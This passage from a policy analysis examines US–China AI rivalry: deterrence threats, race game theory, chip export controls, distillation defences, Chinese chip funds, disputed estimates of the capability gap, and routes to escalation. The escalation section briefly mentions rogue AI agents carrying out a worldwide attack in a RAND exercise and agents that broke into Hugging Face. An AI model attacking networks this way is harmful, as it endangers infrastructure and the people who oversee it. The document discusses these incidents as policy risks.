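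Between 2024 and 2026, MOFCOM threatened retaliation for listings and chip rules, and Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation. Neither made the punishment depend on who built the most powerful AI first or on how carefully they built it. Unless the target gives in, the only effect of such threats in the model is probably to raise enmity, which makes the race more dangerous. MAIM is much closer to a penalty on winning, although it would target an unfinished project.

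### Whether there is a finish line

An article from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, argues that deterrence fails altogether in a winner-takes-all race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because governments that race have already accepted the risk of mutual destruction. A company would not normally build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but in this race a disaster would harm both countries and only the winner would get the prize. A country that held back would lose the race and still be exposed to its rival's dangerous system. The article calls this situation the "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

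*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the suicide region formally and concludes that inspections would help early in the race, because each side could see that the other was nowhere near success. Near the end, inspections could increase the danger, because a country that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out its own unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The paper calls this "breakout" instability, and it resembles the runner-up's gamble in *Racing to the Precipice*. The paper recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize, so that the loser has less reason to rush.

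Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society, that no one can win the race outright. AI improves continuously, competitors copy each advance, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Armies also take time to put new models to use. Graylin notes that the Pentagon can take over a year to certify a model, and cites reports that it planned operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A country a few months ahead could therefore lose its lead before it had deployed the model that put it ahead.

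This is a strong argument against treating today's AI model rankings as a contest for world power. It is weaker if AI will soon do its own research, because copying might then be too slow. But if Graylin is right, a country can survive losing the race, the model's enmity parameter should be well below 1, and threats of punishment can work again.

The disagreement also affects whether repeated dealings will make the two countries cooperate. Graylin says that Washington treats the contest as a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does. Because the two governments deal with each other repeatedly, each could start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from the same game and finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, although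 mutual cooperation would bring the highest growth. Adding repeated rounds to RAND's version makes the competition worse, as does adding the possibility of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes. Repetition usually encourages cooperation only if the players expect the game to continue, and a weapon that could end the game would remove that expectation.

Graylin prefers another game, the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this account, Washington is pursuing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by using ordinary AI in factories and offices. Graylin assumes that neither country can reach superintelligence alone, but needs to show it, because American officials who favour racing think that one country can.

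What leaders believe about the race may matter more than whether they are right. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The others thought there was more time to act. Anything that persuades a president that the first country will keep its lead is therefore likely to shorten the time available for calming a dispute.

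### What has slowed Chinese developers

American defences against distillation had already helped delay Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters and was due in November 2026. The company hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

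These reports rely on unnamed sources, and only one of the delays had already happened. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why Z.AI was behind schedule that month. Moonshot's estimate is a worst case, because existing data centres can apply for licences and Commerce has promised to consider requests case by case.

Kyle Chan told VOA that blocking distillation has a nearer-term effect than limiting computing power because it interferes with post-training for smaller, intermediate releases. Limits on computing power matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models, so much of the chip rule's effect may not appear until well into 2027.

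Developers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power by using what they have more efficiently. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets the model match ones with 2 to 3 trillion. The newspaper also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, so the rule may shift some computing power from Chinese developers to American developers.

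The delay at Z.AI came partly from American companies' technical defences, not from any threat, and any further delay would come from a rule already in force. Bessent's threat of sanctions does not appear to have slowed a Chinese model. MOFCOM's threats do not appear to have slowed an American one either, which is unsurprising because the leading American developers don't depend on Chinese customers. Fear of Chinese retaliation may have helped Chinese developers a little by making Washington reluctant to put Moonshot and DeepSeek on the Entity List.

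### China's own chips

American restrictions have also encouraged China to make its own chips, which could eventually make the restrictions less useful. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI processors in China, down 44 per cent from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. The figures count chips, not computing power, so they don't show that Huawei has nearly caught up. Beijing also contributed to Nvidia's decline by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H200.

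Chinese chip companies set up a $577 million fund in June as American controls tightened, according to Cao (2026), in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*. In July the insurer China Life was about to form another, worth $737 million, according to Feng (2026), in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*. Together the two funds hold less than American technology companies spend on AI in a day, since by Graylin's figures those companies have committed over $800 billion a year. Sales matter more to the Chinese industry than these funds do. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter, according to Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, which argues that a growing home market is paying for the industry's research.

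*Global Times* has an interest in convincing Washington that its controls have failed. But Graylin also believes that they have sped up China's search for alternatives, and Chan expects the shift to make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Neither says that Chinese chips have caught up, and Graylin puts them one or two generations behind. Paul Triolo told VOA that China still struggles to provide enough computing power for training, and called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

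Threats probably influence Chinese companies' choice of chip supplier more than the release of any one model. A company choosing between Nvidia and Huawei has to consider the rules Washington might adopt next year as well as the current ones, and open-ended American threats make foreign supply harder to predict. Chip shares rose in the days before 1 December because investors expected Chinese developers to rely more on domestic chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. But the controls already in force would encourage the same choice without any threats, and China was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022. The effect of the threats cannot be separated from these other causes using the public figures.

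### How the size of the gap becomes an argument

Estimates of the American lead vary so much that they can support almost any argument. Graylin wrote in the spring of 2026 that it had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. ChinaTalk's later estimate was six to seven months. In July, analysts thought that Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). By mid-September, newer models, all American, had pushed K3 down the rankings. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University still called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Chan expects it to widen in the near term.

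Some of the disagreement about the gap between American and Chinese models is only about timing, because the gap looks smaller in a ranking taken just after a Chinese release than in one taken just after several American releases. The rest is about which abilities to measure.

American officials have used the gap to argue against rules at home. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded to K3 by criticising obstacles to new data centres, state regulation of AI and proposals to approve frontier models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race", Sacks wrote, according to News Anyway. But when others in the administration considered restricting Chinese models, Sacks dismissed a "Kimi Panic". Sacks seems to have treated K3 as a reason for fewer rules on American companies, but not as a reason to restrict Chinese ones. These positions are consistent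 if Sacks opposes regulation in general, but in that case China was not the main reason for either.

Qian argues that people in Washington have kept describing China as catching up, even though evaluations over the past year consistently showed that its models were behind. Qian thinks these people mistake China's ambitions for achievements, and a few impressive examples for the whole industry.

Chinese models, rather than Chinese threats, provoked these arguments. Sacks was responding to a product release, and Mike Johnson's warning about losing "the race to China" did not depend on anything MOFCOM had promised to do. A Chinese model near the top of a leaderboard is a very convenient argument for building AI faster. A threat to withhold minerals is a poor one, though it does give American politicians a reason to want more mines.

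### Escalation through trade

A trade dispute is the most likely kind to escalate, because both governments have already shown that they will retaliate. If the US Commerce Department refused most of the licences that data centres need by February, Beijing could bring back its minerals ban, and Washington could answer with higher tariffs. This could lead to a trade war even if neither government intended one at the start. A vague warning from MOFCOM could add to the danger if it led American officials to prepare for the worst.

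This sequence is most likely to stop when the costs reach factories and voters at home, as they did in 2025. But those costs will restrain both governments less as American mines open and Chinese chips improve. A trade war does not require either side to use force, so it would become a military conflict only in combination with something else, such as a crisis over Taiwan.

### Escalation through a cyberattack

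A cyberattack could bring the two countries closer to violence, and AI makes cyberattacks harder to attribute. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played the senior members of the National Security Council during a worldwide attack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the American government, a careless company or a criminal was responsible. By September, Chen Yixin had named American models as a danger to Chinese infrastructure, so Washington would probably have been the first suspect. Rendall and colleagues add that third parties could use advanced AI for large-scale deception. A group that wanted to set the two countries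 against each other could try to make its attack look American or Chinese.

The least certain step in this route is the decision to retaliate before anyone knows who carried out the attack. Governments often discover foreign hackers in their networks and usually respond with protests, criminal charges or quiet operations of their own. A blackout that killed people would put leaders under far more pressure to act quickly. The planned incident channel could give them a way to ask the other government about the attack before retaliating.

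### Escalation through misjudging a rival's AI

Governments can also overestimate the threat from a rival's model. Kimi K3's high ranking in July reflected its general ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which American and British government testers published a week after the model's launch, examined only its ability to hack. In one of the tests, a model must build a complete attack from a known flaw. K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. An American official who judged K3 by its general ranking would have badly overestimated the danger to American networks.

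Chinese officials cannot easily correct the same mistake about Mythos, because they have no authorised access to it. The risk of misjudgement is therefore probably greater in Beijing than in Washington, at least while American companies keep their best models closed and Chinese companies publish theirs.

The worst outcome would be an attack meant to stop a rival from succeeding. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or deny them to a rival. Nuclear weapons make the question more serious. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI could help a country find its opponent's nuclear weapons or disable the systems that control them, which would make a first strike look less suicidal. The opponent would then have to take increasingly ambiguous warnings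 seriously. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quicker to act in a crisis, especially when officials have too much AI-generated data and too little time.

This is the least likely of the three routes, because a leader would have to attack a nuclear power on the basis of an estimate about software. Most leaders would probably doubt such an estimate unless they could see AI improving itself.

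Better information about each other's models would make this kind of mistake less likely, but in the race modelled in *Racing to the Precipice*, more information usually makes an accident more likely. The paper leaves out war, so it cannot be used to compare the danger of an accident with the danger of war. The effect of information also depends on what it shows. The test of K3 showed that China was well behind in hacking, and a country that learns it is far ahead has less reason to cut corners or to attack.
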